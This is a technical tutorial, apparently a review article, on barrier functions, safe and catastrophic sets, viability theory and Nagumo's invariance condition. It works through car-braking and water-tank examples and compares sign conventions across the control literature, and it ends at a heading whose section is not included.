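# Barrier Functions, Safe Sets and Catastrophic Sets

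## Background: states, trajectories and the idea of a safe set

A safe set is the collection of conditions that people accept for a system, and the catastrophic set contains all the others. A barrier function gives every condition a number, which is zero or higher in the safe set and negative in the catastrophic set. These ideas belong to control theory, the branch of engineering and mathematics concerned with steering things that change over time. Engineers have used them for car safety systems, quadrotors and walking robots, and biologists study a similar question in models of living cells, which stay alive only within certain physical limits. The hard part in all these uses is that a system can be well inside its safe set and already be bound to leave it later.

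### States, actions and dynamics

The state x of a system is a full description of it at one moment, usually a list of numbers, and the state space is the set of all possible states. The description is full if also knowing the past would not improve a prediction. Ashby (1952), in *Design for a Brain*, an early book on cybernetics, applied this condition to a person riding a bicycle. The rider's lean was not enough, so Ashby added the angle of the handlebars, the sideways velocity of the points where the wheels touch the road, and the sideways distance between those points and the spot directly below the rider's centre of gravity. Ashby then added the rider's nerves, muscles and joints, so the system had to include both the rider and the surroundings.

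A car heading straight for a wall needs only two numbers: the distance d to the wall in metres, and the closing speed v in metres per second, which is negative when the car backs away. An action, u, is whatever the driver or controller chooses at a given moment. For the car it is the rate at which the closing speed changes, and brakes and engine allow at most 5 m/s² either way. The dynamics are the rule that turns the present state and action into motion:

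- d changes at the rate −v;
- v changes at the rate u, where −5 ≤ u ≤ 5.

Full braking is u = −5. The car's only constraint is d ≥ 2, which does not depend on its speed or on what the driver intends to do next.

The general form of the dynamics is dx/dt = f(x, u), where the rate of change of the state x depends on x and the action u. The resulting path x(t) is called a trajectory. A policy π is a rule that picks an action in each state, u = π(x). Under a fixed policy, the equation becomes dx/dt = f(x, π(x)), which depends only on the state. If f and π are reasonably smooth, exactly one trajectory starts from each state.

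Many authors work in discrete time instead, where the state moves in steps. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, a tutorial on combining machine learning with control, write

xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ, wₖ),

where k counts the steps and w is a disturbance, meaning anything that pushes the state and that the controller does not choose, such as a gust of wind or a patch of ice. They allow two descriptions of w. It may lie anywhere in a known bounded set, in which case an engineer can hope for a guarantee against every disturbance in that set, or it may follow a probability distribution, in which case the natural result is a probability. A real controller often has a further handicap, which their formulation includes: it receives a noisy sensor reading and must choose its action from that, without access to x itself.

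Discrete time is convenient for computers, but it can hide what happens between time steps. Suppose the car is 2.3 metres from the wall, closing at 2 m/s, and the controller brakes fully and holds that action for one second. The car stops, reverses, and finishes the second 2.8 metres away. A log with one entry per second shows 2.3 and then 2.8, both acceptable, but misses that the car was 1.9 metres from the wall after 0.4 seconds.

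### Level sets, gradients and rates of change

Much of the theory uses a function g that assigns a single number to each state, and studies how that number changes. A level set of g contains all the states where g has a particular value, like a contour line on a map. A superlevel set contains all the states where g is at or above that value, like the land at or above 500 metres. The gradient ∇g lists the rate of change of g along each coordinate. It points in the direction of steepest increase, at right angles to the level set.

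As the system moves, g changes at the rate ∇g(x) · f(x, u), which is found by multiplying each entry of the gradient by the velocity of the matching coordinate and adding the products. This rate is the Lie derivative of g. It is zero when the velocity runs along the contour and positive when the velocity points uphill.

The function g = d/v is the number of seconds the car would need to reach the wall at its present speed. Its gradient has the entries 1/v and −d/v². Since d changes at the rate −v and v at the rate u, g changes at the rate −1 − (d/v²)u. At 30 metres and 10 m/s, g is three seconds. It falls by one second per second if the driver coasts (u = 0) and rises by half a second per second if the driver brakes fully.

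The calculation used only the present state and action, so there was no need to work out where the car would be later. This saves little effort for a car, but the trajectories of most nonlinear systems can't be written as formulas. *Characterizing Positively Invariant Sets* (Ghorbal and Sogokon, 2020) describes methods of this sort as a way to reason about behaviour over time without solving the differential equations.

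### Three meanings of "safe"

Write S for the set of acceptable states. For the car, S contains every pair (d, v) with d ≥ 2. Someone who calls a system safe may then be making any of these statements:

- The system is in an acceptable state now: x(0) lies in S.
- It will stay in acceptable states under its present policy: with u = π(x), the state x(t) lies in S for every t ≥ 0.
- Some policy could keep it in acceptable states: at least one π exists for which x(t) lies in S for every t ≥ 0.

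A system that will stay acceptable under its present policy is also acceptable now and could stay so under some policy. The reverse inferences fail. A car rolling at walking pace towards a wall 100 metres away, with the driver asleep, is acceptable now and could stay so, but it will hit the wall under its present policy of doing nothing. A system can also be acceptable now when no policy would keep it so. Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, starts from this problem. A robot may be far enough from an obstacle to pass a check on distance alone and still be unable to avoid a collision, because of its speed, its heading or the obstacle's motion.

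Disturbances make claims about the system's future more demanding, and the order of the quantifiers in those claims matters. The useful claim is that one policy keeps the system in S whatever the disturbance does. It is much easier to show that for each disturbance some policy would keep the system in S, but this helps only if the disturbance is known in advance, as when a driver already knows where the road is icy.

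Writers in the field use "safe" for different items on the list. In *Control Barrier Functions*, a widely used introduction, Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019) call a system safe with respect to a set when the set is forward invariant, meaning that no trajectory that starts in the set leaves it. This is the statement about the present policy, applied to every starting state in the set. It fits the older usage of the computer scientist Leslie Lamport, who introduced safety as a property of programs in 1977. Intuitively, a program is safe if nothing bad happens at any point in a run. *Filtering for Liveness* (2026) discusses forward invariance alongside controlled invariance, which means that admissible actions can keep the trajectory in the set. The paper remarks that when practitioners cannot make S itself forward invariant, they often look for a smaller set inside S that they can.

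Writers use the word "unsafe" in two ways. In *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates*, Prajna and Jadbabaie (2004) use it for the states the system must never enter. Fernández Fisac, in the 2022 lecture *Safe Reinforcement Learning*, calls those states the failure set and keeps "unsafe" for states from which the system can no longer avoid failure. A car three metres from a wall and heading for it at motorway speed is unsafe in the second sense but not yet in the first. Reserving the term "catastrophic set", written C, for the states outside the safe set S removes the ambiguity. A state from which no policy can keep the system in S is then unviable, and it may itself lie in S, as the car's does.

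Biology describes the same gap with the words "dying" and "death". In *Viability Space Decomposition*, McShaffrey and Beer (2026) study organisms as systems with fixed dynamics and limits on what they can survive. Dying takes time and happens while every limit still holds, and death is the moment the trajectory crosses the boundary. They accordingly divide living states into those whose trajectories never cross the boundary and those whose trajectories cross it at some definite later time. Because the dynamics are fixed and there is no policy to choose, this classification can be used to determine whether the organism will stay alive, but not whether a treatment could save it.

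### A short history

The mathematics begins with Mitio Nagumo's 1942 paper *Über die Lage der Integralkurven gewöhnlicher Differentialgleichungen*, which gave a condition under which trajectories that start in a set stay in it. Roughly, the velocity must never point outwards at the set's boundary. Ghorbal and Sogokon recount that many other mathematicians later rediscovered the result independently. Ames and colleagues date one round of rediscoveries, by Bony and Brezis, to around 1970.

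Ashby, who came to the subject through the study of the brain, wanted a definition of survival that an experimenter could apply. He noticed that an animal's variables differ greatly in how much they matter to its survival. Cutting a man's hair from four inches to one is trivial, but a fall in his systolic blood pressure from 120 millimetres of mercury to 30 will soon kill him. Ashby called the important ones "essential variables" and proposed to find them by disturbing each variable strongly and seeing whether the animal recovers or drifts ever further from its original state. He admitted that the division would not be sharp, but thought a rough ranking was enough. By his definition, an animal survives when its line of behaviour takes no essential variable outside given limits. A line of behaviour is what control theorists call a trajectory, so his definition already concerned the system's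 future course rather than a single reading. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) he went further and equated survival with the stability of a set of states, so that theorems about one would apply to the other.

Nagumo's theorem concerns systems whose current state determines how they move. From 1976 the French mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin developed viability theory for systems that can move in several ways from the same state, and economies were among its first applications. His *A Nontechnical Presentation of Viability Theory* (1982) contrasts it with optimal control, which looks for the best trajectory and so assumes a decision-maker who knows enough about the future to evaluate each one. Viability theory requires only that a trajectory respect the constraints at every instant. In Aubin's example, consumers share scarce goods, and the problem is to determine whether prices can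 change over time so that total consumption never exceeds what is available.

In Aubin's sketch of how regulation works, a system can keep its old control as long as the state is in the interior of the permitted region. If the state reaches the boundary and its velocity points outwards, the system must find a new control or enlarge the region. If it can do neither, the trajectory leaves the region. This works where every boundary point offers some velocity that does not lead out, but the car's set S does not meet that condition. A driver who reaches d = 2 with any closing speed has no such velocity available, because brakes change the speed gradually and the speed alone determines how the distance changes. We therefore need to find the part of S from which it is still possible to stay inside, which viability theory calls the viability kernel.

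Computer scientists and control engineers came to these ideas in the 2000s because they needed to verify hybrid systems, in which software switches the behaviour of a physical machine. Prajna and Jadbabaie proposed the barrier certificate, a function whose zero level set separates the forbidden states from every trajectory that begins in a given starting region. The certificate was attractive because it removed the need to compute all the states the system could reach, which earlier methods had tried to do exactly or approximately. Their function is positive on the forbidden states, the opposite of the sign convention above. Ames and colleagues regard the certificates as yet another apparent rediscovery of Nagumo's result.

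A certificate is used to check a system whose policy is already fixed, while a control barrier function is used when the actions are still to be chosen. It is a function that some allowed action can always keep from falling too fast. Wieland and Allgöwer used the name in 2007 for a stricter condition, under which the function may not fall at all. Ames and his collaborators introduced the present approach in 2014 and refined it over the next few years. Control barrier functions have since become a standard tool, and Schoellig and colleagues list them among the recurring themes of a series of conference sessions on learning-based control that has produced 182 papers since 2016.

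### Barriers in numerical optimisation

The word "barrier" came from numerical optimisation, where it has a different meaning. An optimisation routine might search for the cheapest design that satisfies d ≥ 2. A common method adds a penalty such as −log(d − 2) to the cost. The penalty is 0 at d = 3, about 2.3 at d = 2.1 and about 6.9 at d = 2.001, and it grows without limit as d approaches 2, which keeps the search away from the edge. The successive values of d are guesses at the best design rather than states of a system moving through time, so no brakes or engine limit the change from one guess to the next.

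The plain margin d − 2 instead passes through zero at the edge and becomes negative, and safety depends on how fast it changes as the car moves. The two ideas overlapped for a while, since the first control barrier functions of Ames and his collaborators also grew to infinity at the boundary of the safe set. Ames and colleagues now generally prefer functions that equal zero there, because these are still defined outside the set. Noise or an error in the model can push a real machine over the boundary, and its controller then needs a value it can use to bring the machine back.

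## How a viability functional and a threshold divide the states

The car's rule d ≥ 2 combines a quantity, the distance to the wall, with the lowest value of that quantity that people accept. The general construction does the same with a viability functional V, which gives each state x a real number V(x). A higher number means that the state better meets the conditions that must not fail. The threshold θ is the lowest acceptable value of V. Together they divide the state space into two sets:

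- the safe set S contains every state with V(x) ≥ θ;
- the catastrophic set C contains every state with V(x) < θ.

Each state belongs to exactly one of the safe set S and the catastrophic set C. The barrier function B(x) = V(x) − θ moves the dividing value from θ to zero, so B is zero or positive on S and negative on C. For the car, V = d and θ = 2, so B = d − 2.

Adding the same number to V and θ changes neither set. Keeping V and θ separate is still useful because people may agree on how to measure viability but disagree on how much is enough. Raising θ can only remove states from the safe set S, so the safe set for a higher threshold always lies inside the one for a lower threshold.

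Moon, Orosz and Fathy (2026), in *Designing Barrier Functions for Graceful Safety Control*, put two thresholds on one score H. Below b the system is in danger, and at a lower value a it reaches catastrophe. In a battery pack, one burning cell is a danger, and a fire that spreads from cell to cell is a catastrophe. They rescale the score to (H − b)/(b − a), which is 0 where danger begins and −1 where catastrophe begins. In their main example, an object must not hit a wall at 1 metre and should preferably stay beyond 3 metres, so at 2 metres its rescaled score is −0.5. An analyst who uses a single threshold θ has to choose between a and b. If θ = b, the loss of one battery cell counts as catastrophic. If θ = a, the "safe" set includes every state short of catastrophe, even a pack with a burning cell.

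The dynamics do not determine this choice. McShaffrey, Agmon and Beer (2026), in *Matters of life and death in computational cell biology*, reviewed how modellers decide that a simulated cell has died. Some tumour models use a critical level of oxygen, and one model of the bacterium *E. coli* uses the size of a hole in the cell wall. They found almost no consistency between models, and the details are usually in the supplementary materials. Often only the extreme value is clear. In a model that tracks how much of a certain substance a self-destructing cell has cut up, 100% means death, but cells that stop partway sometimes recover. Choosing V for all of humanity raises the same problem, with far less evidence.

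### Where the boundary lies

If V is continuous, small enough changes in the state produce only small changes in V. S is then closed, which means that a sequence of safe states can only converge to another safe state, because values that are all at least θ cannot have a limit below θ. C is open, which means that every catastrophic state has a small region of catastrophic states around it. For instance, if V(x) is 0.5 below θ, then V changes by less than 0.5 between x and any state close enough to it, so those states are catastrophic too.

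When a trajectory leaves S in continuous time, B must pass through zero as it goes from positive to negative. Because states with B = 0 are acceptable, there is a last acceptable moment but no first catastrophic one. The car is still acceptable when d = 2, but it is too close at every later instant. In discrete time, B can jump from 3 to −1 without ever being zero.

S can be closed even if V has jumps, as long as V takes the higher value at each jump. This property is called upper semicontinuity. Suppose θ = 1, and V is 1 for a bridge carrying up to and including 40 tonnes and 0 for a heavier load. Then S is closed. If V were 0 at exactly 40 tonnes, S would not be closed, because loads of 39.9, 39.99, 39.999 tonnes and so on would all be acceptable but would converge to 40 tonnes, which would not be. *On a Strong Robust-Safety Notion for Differential Inclusions* (Maghenem and Karaki, 2022)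 uses the opposite sign for its barrier functions, so it requires lower semicontinuity instead.

Some papers use a strict inequality, as *A Learnable Safety Measure* (2019) does for its safe level sets. With S = {V > θ} and V continuous, S is open, C is closed, and there is a first catastrophic moment. This fits some catastrophes better. For example, Moon and colleagues count an object that is just touching the wall as having collided with it, so their catastrophic set includes its boundary. No instrument can distinguish the two versions when V is a distance, but the choice can matter a great deal when V is a count. If V is the number of working pumps and θ is 2, the strict inequality requires at least three working pumps, while the non-strict one requires only two.

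Another common way to define the unsafe set is to flip the sign of the function and keep the ≥. *Composing Control Barrier Functions for Complex Safety Specifications* (Molnar and Ames, 2023) does this and notes in a footnote that the resulting set includes the boundary. A state with B = 0 then belongs to both the safe and unsafe sets. Defining C as {B < 0} avoids this overlap.

The boundary of S consists of the points that have both safe and catastrophic states arbitrarily close to them. If V is continuous, B is zero at all of these points, but it may also be zero elsewhere. For example, if B = (d − 2)², then B is zero at d = 2 and positive everywhere else, so every state is safe and S has no boundary. V can also be flat at the threshold. If θ = 2 and V equals 2 for every distance between 2 and 5 metres, then B is zero across that whole band, although only one edge of the band borders C.

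These cases cannot occur if ∇B is nonzero at every point where B = 0. B then rises in one direction from each such point and falls in the opposite direction, so both sets have points arbitrarily close to it. The surface B = 0 is therefore exactly the boundary, and it is smooth, with one dimension fewer than the state space. When this condition holds, zero is called a regular value of B. Ames and colleagues include the condition in their main theorem on control barrier functions, and remark that an earlier version of the theorem left it out even though the proof depended on it.

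The function (d − 2)³ shows why they need it. It has the same sign as d − 2 everywhere, so it gives the same S and the same boundary, d = 2. Its rate of change as the car moves is −3(d − 2)²v, which is zero at d = 2 whatever the speed. So a test that checks only whether the function is falling at the boundary, as Nagumo's condition does, would pass a car crossing the line at 20 m/s. With d − 2, the rate there is −v, and the car fails the test.

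### Histories and probabilities

In mathematics, a functional assigns a number to a whole function, such as the path a system has followed over the last hour. If V depends only on the present state, it is an ordinary function, so the term "functional" is broader than necessary. The term is needed when acceptability depends on the past. For example, a dam operator might require that the water level never rise by more than half a metre in an hour. Checking this requires past levels as well as the present one.

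*Control Barrier Functionals* (Kiss, Molnar and colleagues, 2022) develops the theory for systems whose motion depends on earlier states. Its examples of delay include drivers' reaction time and the incubation period of a disease. If the delay is τ, the state at time t is the system's whole path from t − τ to t. The safe set consists of all such paths for which a functional is zero or more. The definitions are almost the same as those for systems without delay, but differentiating the functional requires harder calculus because each state contains infinitely many values, one for each instant of the delay.

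Adding one number to the state is often enough to express a rule about the past in terms of the present state. Suppose two workers stand in the same room of a nuclear plant, where nobody may absorb more than 20 units of radiation in total. One has absorbed 3 units and the other 19, so their positions alone don't show how close each is to the limit. If we add the remaining allowance z to the state, the workers have z = 17 and z = 1, and the rule becomes z ≥ 0.

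Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, use this device in reinforcement learning, where a program learns a policy by trial and error. They start with a budget for the total cost of a run, in which later costs count for less by a factor γ per step, and update the remaining budget by

zₜ₊₁ = (zₜ − lₜ)/γ,

where lₜ is the cost at step t. With a budget of 10, γ = 0.9 and a first cost of 4, the next value is 6/0.9, or about 6.67. Six units of the original budget cover 6.67 units of cost one step later, because those costs count for less. Sootla and colleagues then give an infinite penalty to every state with z < 0, and use a large finite number for it in practice.

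The method relies on costs never being negative. The running total then never falls, so the final total is within the budget exactly when every running total is. If costs could be negative, a run could exceed the budget and return within it by the end, which would satisfy the original limit on the final total but break the new limit on every running total.

According to *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021), a policy needs only the state and the remaining budget, not the rest of the history. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) also assesses feasibility for each pair of state and budget, so the same physical state can be feasible with a large budget and infeasible with a small one. Tracking the budget enlarges the state space, and the resulting problems can be computationally hard. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) cites a 2024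 paper in which McMahan and Zhu added accumulated cost to the state to handle constraints that must hold at every step, and presented both algorithms and hardness results.

A summary can replace the history only if its next value can be computed from its current value and the current state and action. A running total meets this condition, but a 24-hour moving average does not, because updating it requires the reading that is about to drop out. With hourly readings, the controller could store all 24, but in continuous time it would need the full record of the past 24 hours, as in the systems that Kiss and colleagues study.

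The running minimum of V, the lowest value it has taken so far, also meets the condition and is useful when catastrophe is irreversible. Suppose an animal dies because its blood pressure falls too low, and a pump later restores the pressure. If V depended only on blood pressure, the dead animal would be back in S. The running minimum stays below θ, so the animal remains outside S.

An average or total can hide a violation of a limit that applies at every moment. A blood pressure of 30 for ten minutes barely changes the day's average, but it may kill. *Regulatory capacity is not a scalar* makes this argument about physiology. A low accumulated burden from a disturbance is not enough for survival, because the trajectory must also stay in the viable region throughout. The region in that paper can change over time, which can be handled by adding time as a state variable.

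V can also score a probability distribution over states. *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics* (2018) defines a viability function as the negative of the distribution's entropy, which measures how widely the probability is spread. An organism can maintain itself in only a tiny fraction of its possible states, so a widely spread distribution gives those states very little probability, whichever states they are. But low entropy does not guarantee survival, since the probability may be concentrated on states where the organism is dead. The paper also considers the probability of being in a viable state. This measures survival more directly, but it requires specifying the viable states, and even a bacterium's viable states are extremely difficult to specify.

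### Combining several needs

Most systems have more than one condition that must not fail. Suppose a person's supplies of water, food and heat have scores of 1.6, 1.6 and 0.1, where 1 means just enough to live on. The person is freezing to death, but their average score is 1.1, so with θ = 1 they pass with B = 0.1. Using the minimum score instead gives B = −0.9, and they fail.

An average is right if a surplus of one thing can make up for a shortage of another, as with money in several bank accounts, but extra water does not keep anyone warm. Multiplying the scores and taking the cube root penalises a low score more heavily and gives 0.63 here, which fails. But a large enough surplus can still offset a shortage. With scores of 4, 4 and 0.1, the result is 1.17 and the person passes. The minimum is the only one of these rules under which no surplus, however large, can make up for a shortage.

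If each need has its own measure Vᵢ and threshold θᵢ, we can define Bᵢ = Vᵢ − θᵢ and set B equal to the smallest Bᵢ. The state is in S exactly when every need is met, so S is the intersection of the individual safe sets. Zhavoronkov and Mishra (2026), in *Control Laws in Aging and Longevity*, define viability this way for bodily functions such as kidney filtration, and *Rise of nations* models an empire as viable when the activity of each of its centres is above that centre's own minimum.

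Other rules need other combinations. Molnar and Ames use the minimum for "and", the maximum for "or" and a change of sign for "not". A robot that must avoid a rectangular obstacle has to be to the left of it, to the right, above or below. Any one of these is enough, so the correct function is the maximum of four. *Learning Performance-Oriented Control Barrier Functions Under Complex Safety Constraints and Limited Actuation* (2024) writes "at least two of three" as

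max(min(s₁, s₂), min(s₂, s₃), min(s₁, s₃)).

This is the right rule for a plant that needs any two of its three pumps, because one pump can take over from another. The same pump scores as before, 1.6, 1.6 and 0.1, now give 1.6, and the plant passes easily.

Units affect the size of the minimum but not its sign. If a room is 5 degrees above its lowest permitted temperature and its oxygen fraction is 0.02 above the permitted minimum, then B = 0.02. With oxygen in percentage points, B = 2. Any increasing function that is zero at zero can rescale each Bᵢ without changing S, and Molnar and Ames suggest tanh, which keeps every score between −1 and 1. Rescaling can change which need appears most urgent, so anyone who reads B as a measure of urgency has to justify the scales.

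The minimum also has corners. Where two needs tie for the lowest score, its gradient can jump from that of one need to that of the other, and many control methods require a function with a continuous gradient. Molnar and Ames therefore use a smooth stand-in for the minimum of N functions:

B̃ = −(1/κ) ln(e^(−κB₁) + … + e^(−κB_N)).

The lowest score dominates the sum, and more so as κ grows. The result is at most (ln N)/κ below the true minimum and never above it. *Predicted-Flow Control Barrier Functions for Real-Time Safe Optimal Control* (2026) gives the same bound.

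The smooth version errs on the cautious side. If three needs each have Bᵢ = 0.05 and κ = 10, it gives 0.05 − 0.11 = −0.06 and rejects an acceptable state. With κ = 100, it gives about 0.04 and accepts the state. But a larger κ makes the corners sharper. In the limit, the controller in Molnar and Ames's obstacle example has to change its action abruptly at a corner, which real motors may not be able to do accurately.

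The smooth maximum used for "or" overestimates the true maximum, so it can classify an unsafe state as safe. For example, two alternatives that both fail, with scores of −0.05, give about +0.02 when κ = 10. Molnar and Ames correct this by subtracting a buffer of (ln N)/κ. Only two of the rectangle's four conditions meet at any corner, so they can use a smaller buffer, with ln 2 in place of ln 4. *Universal Barrier Functions for Safety and Stability of Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (2025) states the general requirement that the set described by the smooth function must lie inside the true safe set. *Deterministic Non-Smooth Safety via Dual-Algebraic Control Barrier Functions* (2026) avoids smoothing by keeping the exact minimum and maximum and handling the corners directly.

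### What the size of B means

The sign of B shows which set a state is in. We need more information to interpret the magnitude of B as the amount of safety left.

One thing we may want to know is how far the state is from C. For this we need a limit on how steeply V can change. V has Lipschitz constant L if its values at any two states x and y differ by at most L times the distance between them. Let x be safe and y catastrophic. Since V(y) < θ,

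B(x) = V(x) − θ < V(x) − V(y) ≤ L‖x − y‖.

Every catastrophic state is therefore more than B(x)/L away from x, so the distance from x to C is at least B(x)/L. For the car, L = 1 and B = 28, so the distance is at least 28, and in fact it is exactly 28.

Many functions give the same S but take very different values on it. At d = 30, the cube of d − 2 is 21,952. The cube gets steeper without limit as d grows, so it has no single Lipschitz constant, but between 2 and 30 metres its slope is at most 3 × 28² = 2,352. The same argument then guarantees a distance of 21,952/2,352, or about 9.3 metres, which is much weaker than 28. A function such as tanh(d − 2) flattens out instead, and is almost exactly 1 at both 12 metres and 100. *Algebraic Proofs of Path Disconnectedness using Time-Dependent Barrier Functions* (2024) notes that barrier functions are in general not unique, so a value of B means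 little until we know which function produced it.

The signed distance avoids this ambiguity. It is the distance to C for a state in S, and minus the distance to S for a state in C. Its Lipschitz constant is 1, and its absolute value is the margin. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) uses one for a shopping assistant, where it measures how far a bank balance is above the user's monthly cost of living. However, a distance between states depends on how we compare their coordinates. For the car, we would have to decide how many metres are equivalent to one metre per second. A single distance also measures only how close the nearest danger is. *Regulatory capacity is not a scalar* observes that a system may tolerate a large push in one direction and hardly any in another.

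Even an exact distance does not show whether the system can stay safe. When the car is at d = 30, B is 28 whatever its speed, because B = d − 2 depends only on distance. At a closing speed of 20 m/s and full braking of 5 m/s², the car needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop but has only 28 before the limit. It crosses d = 2 after 1.8 seconds, still moving at about 11 m/s, and hits the wall at 10 m/s. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the same braking would stop it in 10 metres, with 18 to spare.

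If the state changes by at most M units of distance per second, the system needs at least B/(LM) seconds to reach C. A driver who starts at 20 m/s and does not accelerate has at least 28/20 = 1.4 seconds. That may be long enough to sound an alarm, but it does not guarantee that any action will help.

Moon and colleagues simulated a similar failure. Their object moved towards the wall at 25 m/s from various starting positions, under a standard safety controller. When it started at 5 metres, it was 2 metres inside the preferred region, so its position score was positive, but it still hit the wall. The simulation put no limit on acceleration, so weak brakes did not cause the collision. The controller guaranteed safety only for combinations of position and speed that met a further condition, and 25 m/s was too fast to meet it at 5 metres. When the object started at 10 metres, it met the condition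 and did not hit the wall.

Ecologists have the same difficulty with scores for endangered species. *A comparison of population viability measures* found that the relationships between these measures were more often curved than straight, and that some measures flatten out. The probability of extinction within 100 years, for example, approaches zero for large populations. It was sometimes zero even for a population in steep decline toward extinction, because the population was large enough to outlast the century.

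For this reason, many control theorists require more of a barrier function than the right sign. *Handling Control System Uncertainty* (2026) requires h to be positive inside the safe set and zero at its boundary, and also limits how fast h may fall. Maghenem and Karaki call a function that meets only the sign conditions a "barrier function candidate". B = V − θ is such a candidate, except that its sign is reversed.

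### Sign conventions

Papers use different sign conventions, so a reader moving between them can easily mistake a safe state for a catastrophic one. The table lists the main conventions. The starting states are those in which the system may begin.

| Function | Safe side | Catastrophic side | Dividing value |
|---|---|---|---|
| B = V − θ | B ≥ 0 | B < 0 | 0 |
| Control barrier function (Ames and colleagues) | h ≥ 0 | h < 0 | 0 |
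| Barrier certificate (Maghenem and Karaki) | B ≤ 0 on the starting states | B > 0 | 0 |
| Barrier certificate with reversed sign (*Algebraic Proofs of Path Disconnectedness using Time-Dependent Barrier Functions*) | v > 0 on the starting states | v ≤ 0 | 0 |
| Two thresholds (Moon and colleagues) | h ≥ 0, with danger between −1 and 0 | h ≤ −1 | 0 and −1 |
| Reciprocal barrier (Ames and colleagues) | finite, zero or positive | not defined | grows without limit |

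The dividing value need not be zero. *Computing Control Lyapunov-Barrier Functions* (2025) defines the safe set as the states where h ≤ 1. Lower values are better under this convention, so the worst of several constraints is their maximum. A smooth maximum is never below the true maximum, so it is the cautious choice here, although it was the risky one above.

A barrier certificate can be positive at states that are not catastrophic, so changing its sign does not always turn it into V − θ. The definition fixes the certificate's sign only on the starting states and the catastrophic states. If the car always starts at least 50 metres from the wall, the function 10 − d has the right signs because it is negative at every starting distance and positive whenever d < 2. It is also positive at 5 metres, which is an acceptable distance.

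Kiss and colleagues note that "control barrier function" often refers to functions that become infinite at the boundary, and that "control safety function" would be a better name for those that are zero there. They keep "control barrier function" because it is more popular and most authors use the terms interchangeably.

Reciprocal barriers need particular care in discrete time. If a car's distance d falls from 2.1 metres to 1.9 between two readings, the function 1/(d − 2) goes from 10 to −10. A controller that only checks whether the value is below some ceiling would accept the second reading, even though the car is already in C.

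## When the safe set keeps its trajectories: invariance and barrier certificates

Once the policy is fixed, the state moves according to dx/dt = f(x). Whether a trajectory that starts in S stays there depends on the rate at which B changes along it, ∇B(x) · f(x).

### Nagumo's condition

A continuous trajectory can leave S only through the boundary, so it makes sense to check the motion there. Konda, Ames and Coogan (2019), in *Characterizing Safety*, give a convenient version of Nagumo's theorem. Suppose that the gradient of B is nonzero wherever B = 0, and that exactly one trajectory starts from each state. Then S is forward invariant if and only if

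∇B(x) · f(x) ≥ 0 at every state with B(x) = 0.

A tank must always hold at least 100 litres. Water flows in at 3 litres per second, and 2% of the contents drains out every second. At exactly 100 litres the tank gains 3 litres per second and loses 2, so the level rises and the condition holds. At 1,000 litres the tank loses 17 litres per second, but this doesn't matter because the loss shrinks as the level falls and would become a gain before the level reached 100.

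The condition allows motion along the boundary. It can also be written without B, which helps when S has corners. If a point starts at x on the boundary and moves in a straight line at its present velocity for a short time ε, it ends at x + εf(x). Nagumo's condition is that the distance from this end point to S, divided by ε, goes to zero as ε does. For example, a point on the rim of a disc of radius 1, moving along the tangent at unit speed, ends up about ε²/2 outside the disc. Dividing by ε leaves ε/2, which goes to zero, so the motion satisfies the condition.

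The assumption about unique trajectories is needed too. *Translation of Nagumo's Foundational Work on Barrier Functions* (Menner and Lavretsky, 2024) is an English version of the 1942 paper, whose first theorem guarantees only that at least one trajectory from each point in the set stays there for some time. Suppose dx/dt = −2√|x| and S is x ≥ 0. The velocity at x = 0 is zero, so the condition holds, and the trajectory that rests at 0 stays in S. But x = −t² also solves the equation from x = 0, and it leaves S immediately. Nagumo excluded such cases later in the paper by limiting how sharply the velocity can change between a state outside the set and the nearest state inside it. The square root exceeds that limit because it is infinitely steep at zero.

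### A limit on how fast B may fall

Many authors use a condition that applies at every state and not only at the boundary:

dB/dt ≥ −αB, for some constant α > 0.

B may fall quickly when it is large but must slow down as it approaches zero. At B = 0 the condition reduces to Nagumo's. To see what it guarantees, multiply B by e^(αt) and differentiate:

d/dt (e^(αt) B) = e^(αt) (dB/dt + αB) ≥ 0.

The product never falls, so it is always at least its starting value B(0). Dividing by e^(αt) gives

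B(t) ≥ B(0)e^(−αt).

If B(0) is zero or positive, the right-hand side is never negative, so the trajectory stays in S. Mathematicians call this proof a comparison argument because it compares B with the solution of the simpler equation dw/dt = −αw. It does not use the gradient of B at the boundary. Nagumo's paper already ends with theorems that compare a whole system with a single equation in this way.

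For the tank, B is the number of litres above 100, and its rate of change is 1 − 0.02B. This is at least −0.02B, so α = 0.02 works. If the tank starts with 1,000 litres, B(0) = 900, and after 100 seconds B is at least 900e^(−2), or about 122, so the tank holds at least about 222 litres. Solving the equation exactly gives 265 litres, so the bound is only moderately conservative.

The bound also applies when the system starts outside S, as long as the condition holds there. A tank that starts 10 litres short can be at most 1.4 litres short after 100 seconds.

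Konda and colleagues allow a more general condition, dB/dt ≥ −μ(B), where μ is a continuous function. The comparison argument still works if μ is locally Lipschitz and μ(0) ≤ 0. Conversely, they prove that if S is forward invariant, such a μ exists, provided that f is locally Lipschitz, B is twice continuously differentiable with a nonzero gradient on the boundary, and the states with B between −δ and δ form a closed and bounded set for every δ.

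### Discrete time

When the state moves in steps, xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ), the matching condition is

B(xₖ₊₁) ≥ (1 − γ)B(xₖ), with 0 < γ ≤ 1.

Applying the condition k times gives B(xₖ) ≥ (1 − γ)ᵏB(x₀), so a trajectory that starts in S stays there at every step. With γ = 1, the condition requires only that the next state be in S. A larger γ would allow the state to leave S; for example, γ = 1.5 would let B fall from 10 to −5. The condition doesn't use the gradient of B. But checking only the boundary of S is no longer enough, because one step can take the state from deep inside S to outside it.

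The step size matters when a discrete model approximates a continuous system. Suppose the tank is simulated in one-minute steps, with the flow held constant during each step. Starting from 1,000 litres, the simulated tank loses 17 × 60 = 1,020 litres in the first step and ends at −20 litres, although the real tank never falls below 100. In this simulation γ is 0.02 times the step length in seconds, so the guarantee holds only for steps of 50 seconds or less.

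*Converse Barrier Functions via Lyapunov Functions* (Liu, 2020) adds disturbances to the discrete condition. From every state with B ≥ 0, the next state must also have B ≥ 0 for every disturbance up to a given size.

### How B = x³ passes the boundary test

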